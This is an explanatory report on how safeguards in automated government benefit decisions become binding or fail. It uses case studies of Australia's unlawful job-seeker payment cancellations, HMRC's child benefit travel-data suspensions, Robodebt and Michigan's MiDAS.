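# Making safeguards binding in automated government decisions

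## What makes a safeguard on an automated government decision structural?

Governments use computers to decide who gets a benefit, who owes a debt, who qualifies for care and who may enter a country. An automated decision is a government decision about a person that a computer makes, or shapes so much that an official plays only a small part. Australia's parliament authorised computer programs to make social security decisions in 2001, and similar provisions now appear in 46 of the country's laws, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024). Every US state was already running a large part of its public benefits by computer in 2008, when the law professor Danielle Citron described the effect on people's legal protections in *Technological Due Process*.

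Agencies automate because they handle enormous numbers of cases under complicated law, and a program applies the same rule every time. Automation also saves money. Citron reports that Florida cut the staff of its Department of Children and Family Services by 43% after automating its benefits, which also left fewer people who could notice a wrong result.

Adverse decisions, such as suspensions, penalties, debts and denials, take something from a person or refuse them something. Such a decision takes effect when it changes the person's position, for instance when a payment stops. Governments use safeguards, such as a warning letter, a hearing or a second look by an official, to prevent or correct wrong decisions. A safeguard is structural if the decision cannot take effect, or has no legal force, unless someone has completed that step. Many safeguards are not structural, so the payment stops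 on schedule even if nobody did the check.

### Kinds of system

Most of the systems at issue use fixed rules written by programmers, not machine learning. According to the Attorney-General's Department, most automated decision-making in Australia's federal government runs on fairly simple rules of this kind, such as approving a payment if the applicant is over 18. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) calls these systems hand-coded and gives the benefit platforms of Florida (ACCESS), Texas (TIERS) and California (CalWIN) as examples.

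Data matching compares records from two sources to flag people whose entries disagree, such as a man who declared less income than the tax office has on record. The program must first determine whether two records belong to the same person, and it can get that wrong too. The US Federal Parent Locator Service matches child-support orders against a national database of new employees. It has flagged people who owed nothing, and some lost part of their wages before they received any notice.

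A risk score is a number that estimates how likely something is. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a screening tool scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using a logistic regression that its developers fitted to past child welfare records. This is machine learning, because the computer derives the rule from past cases instead of a programmer writing it, but the model is simple enough that an auditor can read its weights and see which facts raise a score. Even experts cannot do this with more complex models.

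Scholars disagree about whether fixed rules should be called "AI". The label matters a lot for diagnosing what went wrong, though it hardly matters to the person whose payment stops. In a sample of 91 much-cited papers on AI in government, Rystrøm and colleagues found that 31% opened with the dangers of one kind of system and then studied another. Worries about inscrutable algorithms are little help in diagnosing a benefits program whose fault is one wrong line in a table of rules. Someone can find and correct that line, but until they do, the program will make the same mistake for everyone with the same facts.

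### The steps of one adverse decision

In an invented case, a man receives a weekly unemployment payment, which the law ends if he earns more than 800 in a month. On 1 March the tax office sends the benefits agency a file that lists wages of 900 from a bakery. The table shows the steps in the decision after that and where the common safeguards apply.

| Step | In the example | Safeguard at this step | Mistake it could catch |
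|---|---|---|---|
| Data arrives | The wage file comes in | Verification of the record | The wages belong to another man of the same name |
| The agency finds a fact | The program enters earnings of 900 for February | Verification with the employer or the man himself | The 900 covers two months of work |
| The agency applies the legal test | 900 is over 800, so he no longer qualifies | Human review, written reasons | An exception in the law applies to him |
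| Notice goes out | A letter gives him until 14 March to respond | Notice, hearing | Anything he can show from his own papers |
| The payment stops | 15 March: the decision takes effect | | |
| Afterwards | He has no income and complains | Appeal to a tribunal, a court or an ombudsman | Any of the above, some months late |

Safeguards with the same name can come before or after a decision takes effect. A letter can go out two weeks before a payment stops or two days after, and only the earlier letter gives the recipient a chance to prevent the loss. Hearings can also come before or after. For Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, courts require the state to offer a hearing before it ends someone's cover, under a line of cases that began with the Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970.

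Safeguards also depend on one another. A reviewer who checks only the legal test will see that 900 is more than 800 and approve the result, because the mistake was made one step earlier. A hearing does little to help someone who does not know what to argue against. Citron gives the example of a sixty-year-old woman in Colorado who loses her apartment, spends two weeks at her sister's and then lives on the street. She is homeless under federal food stamp rules, since a stay of up to ninety days in someone else's home does not change that, but the state's computer system does not classify her that way. The caseworker may have misrecorded the stay, or the program may contain a wrong rule about relatives, and she cannot find out which.

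Another weakness of safeguards that come after the effect is that most of them depend on the injured person to act. The Attorney-General's Department distinguishes these from duties that bind an agency without anyone having to ask. With the unlawful Australian debt scheme Robodebt in mind, it adds that a great deal of harm can happen before appeals stop it.

An appeal can be a merits review or a judicial review. In a merits review, a tribunal or another official decides the case again on the facts, so the man can bring his payslips and the tribunal can find that he earned 450. In a judicial review, a court examines only whether the decision was lawful. It might set the decision aside because the agency never sent the letter, and leave the agency to decide again, quite possibly with the same result.

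Whether a program can properly apply a legal test depends on the kind of test. Some tests are arithmetic, while others give the official discretion, a legal power to choose between outcomes, and oblige the official to consider that choice. The word "may" is the usual sign of discretion in a statute. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal bills, adds less obvious cases in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), including whether someone "has made reasonable efforts" and whether an action is in the public interest. A program that turns such a question into a fixed cut-off removes the consideration that the law requires, which lawyers call fettering the discretion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) therefore advises agencies not to automate discretions until they have outside legal advice, and notes that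 the courts have not yet settled whether an official must exercise every discretion in person.

Not everyone thinks the rule against fettering should survive. Just Security's *Process Rights and the Automation of Public Services through AI* weighs the risk that people will treat similar cases differently against the risk that machines will miss relevant differences between cases. The essay argues that if machines become good enough, human intervention will make public services worse, and legal review should focus on whether an agency has properly tested and certified its system. This is a serious argument about allocation on average, but it is weaker for a person whose circumstances nobody foresaw, unless an official still has an override, meaning both the power and the practical means to replace the computer's result.

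### Stated and structural safeguards

Suppose two agencies want an official to check employment records before a payment is stopped. The first puts this instruction in its manual. The second changes its payment software to reject any stop order unless the case file contains an employment-record check from the past thirty days.

Suppose two agencies require an official to check a file before stopping someone's payments. At the first agency, the check is only a line in the manual. This is a stated safeguard, one that a law, policy or manual calls for but that the process can run without. The second agency has built a gate, a point in a process that blocks the next step until set conditions are met. The two agencies behave identically when officials do every check. But if a backlog builds up and an official skips the check on forty files, forty payments stop at the first agency, while at the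 second they continue because the gate blocks the system from stopping them.

Official guidance consists largely of stated safeguards. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide is an example. Its checklist for agencies includes identifying whether a person should have notice before a decision, testing the rules and making sure that people can seek review. The advice is sensible, and some of it restates legal duties, but an agency could leave the checklist blank and still switch its system on.

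Humanitarian aid offers a small example of the other approach. *AllotNet* (2026) describes a model that ranks households for assistance and was tested on an artificial population. Under its "queue-not-reject" rule, the software can make a household wait but cannot turn it away. The rule is a hard constraint, so no combination of scores can outweigh it. *AllotNet* cites the record of automated welfare, including Robodebt, as the reason for this design. The rule limits the effect of a bad ranking but doesn't make the ranking more accurate.

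Gates also have limits. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a formal study of when people may justifiably rely on AI systems, defines these limits precisely. It models a run of a system as a sequence of steps, some of which the system controls. A run complies with the policy if every controlled step was allowed, given the record of events and the state of things at that moment. The safeguard cannot stop steps outside the system's control, and its decisions can depend only on the information it observes.

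Both limits apply to the second agency. If a regional branch can also stop payments by telephoning the bank, the gate does not prevent those stops. The software also checks only for an entry in the case file, which an official can type without opening any employment records. The gate therefore guarantees that no payment is stopped through the software without an entry, but it ensures that an official checked the records only to the extent that the entry is hard to fake.

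### By law and by construction

A safeguard can be structural in law, meaning that a decision made without it has no legal force, or in the system's design, meaning that the system cannot proceed without it. A safeguard can be structural in one of these ways without the other.

A safeguard can be legally binding without being built into the software, as American benefits systems have shown. The constitutional guarantee of due process entitles people to notice before the state takes away a benefit, yet Citron records that CalWIN and TIERS both ended people's benefits without it. Something similar happened in Australia, where the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated automatic cancellations of income support that took no account of the job seeker's circumstances. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* lists that August 2025 investigation under the heading "when the law is changed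 but the system isn't".

A legal consequence has force, since an agency may have to repay what it withheld if its decision is invalid. But someone first has to discover the defect and bring it to a court, and until then the person affected has to pay rent without that money.

The way software is built can override the law in practice. Florida made ACCESS the only way to apply for public assistance, and applicants had to choose their status from a menu. In 2005 the menu had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, although state law entitled such relatives to apply. Caseworkers could not overrule the software because they had no other way to enter an application. No legislature or agency head had decided to exclude these relatives, but the missing option kept them out more thoroughly than most statutes could, until the department settled a lawsuit and agreed to fix the form.

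Software can also bind the officials who use it. US disability examiners write up their decisions in a program called eCAT. Tech Policy Press' *When government algorithms quietly become rules* points out that if the program has no place for a line of reasoning, that reasoning never reaches the file a court later reads. The judge cannot tell that the software, rather than the examiner, left it out.

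Software can also enforce a safeguard that no law requires. An agency might decide on its own to make officials type their reasons before the software will issue a refusal. That check would work from the first day, but the next software release could remove the field without anyone breaking a rule. A safeguard is sturdier when it is structural in both software and law. The software prevents ordinary lapses, and the law gives the injured person something to rely on when the software fails or somebody changes it.

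### Citron's early statement of the problem

Citron starts from a distinction in American administrative law between deciding one person's case, which requires notice and a hearing, and making a rule for everyone, which requires giving the public a chance to comment. An automated benefits system does both at once. It decides each case by applying a rule that a programmer may have altered when translating policy into code. The altered rule then applies to everyone without public comment, and the individual gets a notice that cannot explain it.

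Her main evidence is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which contained more than nine hundred incorrect rules between September 2004 and April 2007. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer on the basis of income and asset limits that appeared in no law. The state's error rate for food stamps was about 2.9% before the launch and 7.4% a year after it, when the national rate was 5.5%. The count of incorrect rules comes from notes the state issued as it made corrections, so it leaves out errors nobody had found. The error rate does not separate bad code from bad data or from caseworkers struggling with a new system. Still, the notes are unusually direct evidence because they list the rules one by one, often with the regulation each had broken.

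Citron also explained why courts would be slow to help. Under the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a court considering an extra procedure weighs the person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the cost to the government. Suppose an expert charges $50,000 to trace a fault in the code that cost the claimant $200. A court that considers only that claimant would weigh the full $50,000 against $200 and reject the expense. But if the same fault cost ten thousand people $200 each, the expert's work could recover $2 million, and correcting the program for all future cases would cost almost nothing more.

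*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) summarises her thesis that automation tends to erode procedural safeguards by default, and that restoring them takes deliberate design. It connects this with an older finding by the public administration scholars Bovens and Zouridis that computerisation moves discretion from front-desk officials to the people who design the system. An official who could soften a rule for one family may have no way to do so once the rule is in code.

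Several of Citron's remedies were themselves stated safeguards. She wanted agencies to train hearing officers to doubt the computer and to have them explain in writing how far they had relied on it. An agency can neglect these duties as easily as it neglected notice. Other proposals came closer to being structural. Software would be required to generate an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each small decision, so that no contractor could leave it out to save money. Screens could include fields that require officials to enter their reasons. Contracts could bar a state from accepting a vendor's system, and so from using it to make decisions about anyone, until the system had passed a set of test cases written by independent policy experts.

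## How did required checks drop out of two recent benefit systems?

Colorado's faulty rules arose when programmers turned policy into code. In two more recent cases, the trouble began when the law or procedure behind an existing process changed. Australia's parliament rewrote a section of social security law in 2022, but the software that applied the section did not change. In 2025, the British tax authority changed the order of steps in its process before a large rollout. The Australian system uses fixed rules, and the British one uses data matching.

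### How Australia cancelled a payment

Most Australians on unemployment payments have to do tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Since July 2018, a scheme called the Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised people who miss them. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and Services Australia pays and cancels benefits. Contracted companies known as providers set most people's tasks and record who missed them.

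The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes a long path to cancellation. A person who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits Services Australia interviews the person, and anyone it considers capable of the tasks enters the "Penalty Zone". The first failure in that zone costs a week's payment and the second two weeks'. The third ends the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again. In 2025 the ordinary payment was between A$715.10 and A$836.50 a fortnight, while researchers put the poverty line for a single adult at A$978.

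Section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act governs these penalties. Before 8 April 2022, an official had to decide whether the person had persistently failed to do the tasks and whether they had a reasonable excuse. If they had failed without an excuse, the official "must" reduce or cancel the payment. An amendment then replaced "must" with "may", so an official who had rejected someone's excuse also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate in that person's circumstances. The government's explanatory memorandum for the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

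The software still followed the old section. An official would speak to the job seeker, decide about the excuse and record the result. If the result was a failure, the program cancelled the payment at once. It gave officials no opportunity to consider the new question, and they didn't consider it on their own initiative either. The Act permits automated decisions and an official took part in every case, so the defect was neither automation alone nor the lack of a human. Between April 2022 and July 2024, this process cancelled 985 payments, affecting 964 people, and the Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful.

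### What the policy and legal teams assumed

DEWR told the Ombudsman that it wanted the amendment to "better reflect existing practice", so it planned no changes to procedures or software. The policy team, which instructed the department's lawyers, assumed that the lawyers knew how the cancellations worked, including the automated part. The lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording would do, and didn't consider its effect on automated cancellations. As a result, neither team noticed the legal problem. DEWR later said that the amendment wasn't designed to support automation.

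In April 2021, a month before the bill went to parliament, Services Australia asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and said that a meeting on this and other points was "critically important". The agencies met on 27 April. In an email afterwards, DEWR answered the question about the section's wording by restating its intention that the bill would support existing processes, and recorded that Services Australia had identified no impacts. The material that the Ombudsman reviewed contains no further objection, and Services Australia could not produce a record of how it had satisfied itself about the change.

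The Ombudsman acknowledges that this amendment was a small part of a large bill and that the agencies had a tight timetable. But DEWR had reason to be careful with this program. Its IT staff had found in April 2020 that a fault was keeping people in the Penalty Zone too long. They found a similar fault in June 2021, and the two affected 1,165 people. DEWR did not release fixes until August and September 2023, and the fixes caused another fault that wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people.

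### Why quality assurance missed it

Both agencies had quality assurance, some of it extensive. DEWR reviewed demerits and compliance histories, trained decision-makers and tested each software release against its "business rules", the written specification of what the program should do. Such tests catch departures from the specification, but after April 2022 the program matched its specification and the statute had changed. The Ombudsman could not establish that DEWR's tests ever compared the software with the law.

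Services Australia came closer to catching the error because its checking system covered whether legislation supported a decision. But the agency believed that the legislation supported automatic cancellation, so unlawful cancellations looked correct. A separate team investigated cases in which a customer had suffered serious harm, but it probably would not have picked these up either, because one of its criteria was evidence of poor administration and the cancellations did not look irregular. The Ombudsman's standing advice is to start testing from the legislation itself and to repeat the tests after every system modification. Even that might have missed this error if DEWR had taken "modification" to mean a change to the code, because the code had not changed.

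A review by the consulting firm Deloitte, completed in June 2025, also found that the program's logic did not match the policy or the legislation. The system had become so unstable that Deloitte could give no assurance about the decisions it produced.

### The delay before the pause

External lawyers advising DEWR on another matter raised the problem in September 2023. The department took almost six weeks to formally ask for advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the first warning, and received the final advice that September.

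Cancellations continued in the meantime. The Ombudsman is unsure whether DEWR should have paused them in September 2023, when it knew only of a risk, but considers that the March draft gave it enough to act on. In the Ombudsman's view, DEWR passed the risk to job seekers instead of carrying it itself. A pause would have been cheap, since continuing to pay everyone would have cost roughly A$50,000 a month. That estimate assumes the average rate of about 36 cancellations a month and the roughly A$1,445 a person that DEWR later paid in compensation.

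The pause was also limited to cancellations under section 42AF(2). The program could still cancel payments under section 42AM, which applies to people who do not re-establish contact with their provider within four weeks of being told to. Another 45 people lost their payments automatically under that section before DEWR paused those cancellations too, on 24 September 2024.

DEWR made no public announcement in July. It briefed the Ombudsman's office in late November 2024, and the Secretary gave a Senate committee the figure of 964 people in February 2025. That same month, Services Australia was still sending a letter warning that another failure might lead to cancellation.

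### The Digital Protections Framework

The 2022 amending Act also added a system-wide safeguard by requiring the DEWR Secretary to make a legal instrument, the Digital Protections Framework, dealing with natural justice, human rights, transparency, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility. The minister had presented the framework as an answer to critics who doubted that automated employment services would treat people ethically.

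DEWR drafted the instrument and consulted on it during 2022 and 2023. After the royal commission into Robodebt reported in July 2023, the Secretary postponed the work so that it would fit with the government-wide rules on automated decisions that the Attorney-General's Department was preparing. In August 2025, more than three years after parliament had imposed the duty, the framework still did not exist. The Ombudsman saw some sense in avoiding inconsistent rules but pointed out that the Secretary could have made the instrument and revised it later.

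Although the Act said "must", this was only a stated safeguard, because Parliament set no deadline and DEWR and Services Australia could go on penalising people whether or not the instrument existed. It is less clear whether the framework would have prevented the unlawful cancellations. The Ombudsman thinks it could have reduced the risk, because it would have required reasonable steps to assure the quality of automated processes. DEWR said the draft mostly put existing protections into law, and those protections had missed the error.

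### What the missing question was worth

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) covers who had lost payments and how DEWR was making amends. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment service. About a quarter of the affected job seekers had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness.

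DEWR chose to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an official had used the discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964, and 604 of them had received a total of A$872,963.80. By the department's own test, lawful use of the discretion would have changed the outcome for about two thirds of the people affected. The true share may be higher, because DEWR's files sometimes held too little to show a loss. In those cases it asked people for more information, sometimes about events three years earlier, and 54 of the 361 people it asked supplied any. The Ombudsman called this approach unfair because it made job seekers produce evidence when the agencies had made the error.

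The same investigation shows a check that worked. Services Australia had to check whether the person had a reasonable excuse before imposing a penalty, and the process included that step. Of the 18,170 alleged failures it investigated between April 2022 and July 2024, it rejected 27% after talking to the job seeker. The most common reasons were medical conditions and confusion about the requirement.

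But the excuse check came too late to prevent payment suspensions. In the Penalty Zone, a person's payment is suspended as soon as they miss a task, while everyone else gets five business days to explain or get back in touch. The Ombudsman recommended giving people in the Penalty Zone the same five days. Services Australia did not accept this, saying the decision belonged to DEWR. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025) accepts the recommendations "as they pertain to the department".

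### Australia's restart in October 2026

The government then put A$44 million into the repair, most of it for human decision-makers who would consider people's individual circumstances, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). In DEWR's *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (August 2026), the Secretary promised to resume paused penalties only once the decision-making processes and IT systems complied with the law.

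DEWR resumed two of them on 26 October 2026, according to its *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework*. These were cancellation for failing to reconnect with a provider, the provision behind the 45 later cases, and suspension for refusing work. The department expects to resume the rest in early 2027. People Matters, a trade news site, reported that the rest include the penalties for persistent failures under which the 964 people lost their payments.

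Welfare groups want the whole scheme abolished. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) published a joint statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, with four other members of DEWR's own reference group. They say the department has not shown how it fixed the unlawful decision-making, and that in one year before the pause it cancelled more than 80,000 payments under the rules it was about to revive. The Australian Council of Social Service added that the Digital Protections Framework was still not in place four and a half years after the Act. Another signatory, Economic Justice Australia, estimates from its own analysis that roughly 310,000 people had payments illegally cancelled. The Ombudsman has noted concerns about section 42AM cancellations but has not ruled on the number.

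Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reports that the department points to "necessary IT changes" and "improved guidance and training". Guidance and training are stated safeguards, so much depends on the IT changes, particularly whether the program now blocks the cancellation of a payment until an official has recorded a decision on the person's circumstances.

### Britain's pilot with travel data

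HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but after a claim starts, HMRC may not hear from the family again until the child turns 16. HMRC estimated that it overpaid £270 million in 2024–25, or 2.0% of spending on the benefit, often because claimants had moved abroad without telling it.

The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains that the Home Office holds records that could help to find claimants who have left the UK. These are mainly the passenger details that carriers submit before a journey. They show that someone intended to travel, so a person who cancels at the last minute can look like a person who left. HMRC at first used only flight records, so a family who flew to France and came home by ferry could appear never to have returned.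 The Home Office warned HMRC that it could not determine residency from this data alone.

HMRC therefore combined it with a second source. In a pilot from March to December 2024, it sent the Home Office details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants and got back 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. It removed 79 for other reasons, such as the claimant's death. Experienced staff then searched the payroll tax system, Pay As You Earn (PAYE), for signs that the person had kept working in the UK. This cleared 527 people, about 12% of the original matches, and HMRC continued paying them without contacting them.

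HMRC opened enquiries on the remaining 3,656 claims, immediately stopping payments and writing to ask for proof of residence. It took the result, that 61% of these claims turned out to be ineligible, as support for stopping payments first. That is a high rate for such exercises, but 1,411 eligible claimants still went without the benefit while they proved their case. The payroll check also could not pick up self-employed claimants, because PAYE does not cover them.

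### The workshop that moved the payroll check

HMRC had planned to use compliance staff from the tax credits system for the national rollout, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. Reading payroll records takes judgement, because payments can have gaps, an occupational pension can look like a wage, and a company director may draw a UK salary while living elsewhere. HMRC concluded that the check was too complicated for inexperienced staff to do at the start.

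In May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy staff on the project held a workshop and moved the payroll check to the end of the enquiry, after the payment had stopped. HMRC told the auditors that these staff had felt empowered to make this decision at their own level. No senior official was responsible for the whole project. An internal audit in December 2025 found that nobody had formally assessed the risks of the change.

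Outside reviewers didn't catch it either. A cross-government board that reviews this kind of data sharing had recommended the wider rollout based on the pilot, in which the payroll check came first. HMRC did not tell the board about the new order of checks before final approval in July 2025, because it regarded the matter as internal, and the rules did not require it to report changes made after the pilot. The board has since said it would expect to be told about major changes.

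Two more changes made things worse. The workshop approved a 14-page letter for anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area. It contained more than 70 questions and had not been tested on claimants. The Home Office's matching also began to cover absences over the past five years instead of the past twelve months. HMRC had not planned this and noticed it only after the rollout had begun. The longer window made HMRC more likely to query a family about an absence that ended before the child was born.

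HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week in August 2025 and thousands a week from mid-September. By around mid-October, the volume of calls from claimants showed that something was wrong. HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, the busiest of the rollout. It stopped opening new enquiries at the end of the month, after suspending payments to 23,794 claimants.

HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making, because a member of staff suspended each payment by hand, following guidance. Staff did make the suspensions, but they had little to decide beforehand. The computer match selected the people, the initial check no longer included the payroll evidence that might have cleared them, and opening an enquiry meant suspending the payment.

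### What the British figures measure

To compare the two stages, the National Audit Office counted every match HMRC investigated, including people the payroll check cleared. The larger denominator lowers the pilot's figure from 61% to 54%. The figures are as of April 2026.

| Outcome | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
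| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%), before any payment stopped | 5,327 (22%), after payments had stopped |
| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 (3%) |

HMRC says the percentage fell from 54% to 38% because it later decided to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone. The National Audit Office agrees that this probably lowered the standard of evidence, so some of the claims in the "eligible" row may be wrong. The five-year window could also have contributed to the fall. Moving the payroll check could not have caused it directly, because both percentages count the people whom the check cleared, regardless of when it took place.

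HMRC stopped the benefit of 5,327 people although its own payroll system held evidence that they were working in the UK. The payroll check that eventually cleared them was simpler than the one in the pilot and tended to favour claimants, so the original check might have cleared fewer. At the pilot's rate, the original check would have spared about 3,000 families.

Among people whose payments stopped, 39% in the pilot and 59% in the rollout turned out to be eligible or, in the rollout's terms, cleared. Around 800 claimants in the rollout lived in Northern Ireland, where people can fly out of Belfast, fly back to Dublin and drive home across the border with no record of the crossing.

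### The repairs and the capped restart

HMRC brought back a simplified payroll check by the end of October and trained the new staff to do it. By mid-November this had led HMRC to reinstate 5,327 payments automatically and backdate them. This quick repair casts some doubt on the May workshop's reasoning, because temporary staff could evidently run a simplified check once trained.

HMRC also apologised, gave people four more weeks to send evidence and offered compensation to those who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200. It had settled 93% of the eligible claims by the end of December 2025 but could not tell the auditors how long payments had been stopped on average. It measured the fraud and error it found but did not directly measure what happened to claimants. The rollout still saved an estimated £60 million, but this was less than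 the £128 million HMRC had expected for the first year, largely because it completed fewer enquiries.

In March 2026 HMRC started again with a different order of steps. Staff now check payroll records before HMRC contacts a claimant. The claimant then has a month to answer the first letter, and payments continue during that time. If the claimant doesn't answer, HMRC suspends the payment and allows another month before making a final decision. The travel data now includes ferries and the Channel Tunnel, and HMRC leaves out Northern Ireland claimants who travelled to Ireland.

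It also restarted slowly, with at most 50 new enquiries a week, rising to 100 from the second half of April. A separate team checked the handling of every case, and a new working group led by a director decides when to take on more. The new sequence protects people who reply to the letter, but someone who never receives it still loses the payment after a month unless the payroll check has already cleared them.

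### Comparing the two failures

Australia added a check to its law but never built it into the system, while in Britain an operational change at HMRC removed a check that had worked. This difference affected how long each failure lasted. The Australian software did not change when the amendment took effect, so people saw no sudden difference to complain about. It took 17 months for a lawyer to notice, and almost ten more for the department to act. HMRC's change affected thousands of families within weeks, and their phone calls exposed it.

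The Australian job seekers had the stronger legal position, because a statute required an official to consider their circumstances. British claimants had no equivalent rule requiring HMRC to check payroll records. HMRC relies on a discretion in child benefit law to suspend payments when someone's eligibility is in question, and its staff had devised the payroll check as good practice for the pilot. The British claimants' quicker remedy owed more to publicity, pressure from members of parliament and HMRC's ability to clear cases in bulk than to the law.

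A gate would also have helped more at HMRC than in Australia. If HMRC's software had blocked any suspension of a payment without a payroll result, staff at the May workshop would have had to ask someone to change the program before they could move the check, and that request might have reached a person with the authority to refuse it. In Australia, nobody would have built the gate, because both agencies believed that the amendment changed nothing. Someone would first have had to compare the new section with what the program did.

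## Why do agencies promise checks without requiring them?

The British payroll check moved because HMRC was short of experienced staff, and the Australian cancellations went ahead because nobody had compared an amendment with a program. Both look like mistakes, but two older systems, Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, are harder to explain that way because their designers intended them to work without the missing check. Robodebt and MiDAS used data matching and fixed rules, not machine learning.

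### Savings that depended on skipping the check

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS), later renamed Services Australia, ran from 2015 to 2020 to recover suspected overpayments of benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the scheme used tax office figures that covered a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the program divided annual earnings evenly over the 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each one. If the average was higher, DHS asked the person to prove that they had reported correctly. If they could not, or did not answer, DHS demanded repayment.

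Suppose an unemployed person gets A$600 a fortnight, can earn A$100 without losing any of it, and loses 50 cents for every dollar above that (these rules are invented). A woman has no work from July to December, truthfully reports no income, and collects A$600 for 13 fortnights. In January she starts a job at A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. By the end of the tax year in June, she has earned A$26,000. The program averages this over the whole year and treats her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 when she had no work. That income would have reduced each payment by A$450, so the program calculates a debt of 13 × A$450, or A$5,850.

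She owes nothing, but to prove it she needs payslips showing that she earned her wages in the second half of the year. They might be hard to find, since the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year.

Averaging gives the right answer when someone's earnings are steady, and DHS had occasionally used it before Robodebt. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), staff usually averaged with the person's agreement and with other evidence that the average was realistic. Robodebt removed that condition. In 2014 DHS compared averaged debts with manually calculated ones and found that just over 95% differed. The figure doesn't show the size or direction of the differences, but it was a clear warning against treating an average as proof.

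The Department of Social Services (DSS), a separate department, was responsible for benefits law. Its lawyers advised in late 2014 that debts calculated from averaged income might not be consistent with the legislation, and in January 2015 DSS told DHS that the scheme needed a change in the law. DHS replied with a draft briefing that no longer mentioned averaging or legislation. That March, a cabinet committee approved a proposal that included a promise of "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a DHS general manager had intentionally misled DSS officials while the proposal was being prepared.

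The Royal Commission tied this conduct to a powerful drive for savings and concluded that the government could not have reached the promised amount without averaging. The budget counted on savings of A$4.772 billion over eight financial years. The scheme delivered about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million to run and unwind, a net loss of A$565 million. One reason for the loss was that the online system failed so badly that DHS had to hire large numbers of people to handle enquiries, the kind of expense automation was supposed to avoid.

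DHS promised a check. In April 2015, a policy adviser in the department supported the plan as long as people had the chance to declare their income for each fortnight and averaging was the last resort. But in a pilot with 2,600 people that May and June, about 60% did not respond, far more than assumed in the budget. Since the process allowed averaging when people did not respond, the "last resort" became a routine way of calculating debts. This is a clear example of a stated safeguard, because the check consisted of hearing from the person, but DHS sent the demand whether or not it heard anything.

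Robodebt therefore strongly supports the savings explanation, but the Royal Commission found no evidence that the two compliance officials who first proposed averaging knew then that it was unlawful. They had misread a section of the Social Security Act that allows averaging in limited circumstances. Pressure for savings seems to have mattered more later, when it made people unwilling to hear that the idea would not work. This pressure explains little about the job-seeker cancellations, which a pause would have stopped at very little cost.

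### Who pays for a wrong decision

An agency may also skip a check because somebody else bears the consequences of its mistakes. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency is the usual example. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 and, according to the state auditor, may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency hired private companies to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, partly to raise revenue.

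From October 2013 to August 2015, the system could find a person guilty of fraud and impose a penalty without anyone looking at the case. The state later acknowledged failing to have a human double-check the results, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). People lost wages, tax refunds and, in some cases, their homes.

The often-cited 93% error rate for MiDAS comes from a partial review in 2016. The agency had examined 22,427 of 53,633 computer-made fraud findings and confirmed fraud in 1,462 of those, or 6.5%, as Bridge Michigan reported from data released by Congressman Sander Levin. Later reviews covered more cases and found lower error rates. The last two rows of the table come from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), and the batches overlap.

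| Review | Kind of case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings not upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Computer only | 22,427 | 93% |
| To May 2017 | Some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Final, August 2017 | Computer only | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final, August 2017 | Referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The best single figure for the fully automated findings is therefore 85%, but that includes people who did owe money. In most of the reversals in the final review, the person had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to defraud anyone. The missing check was an inquiry into intent, which cannot be done by comparing wage records.

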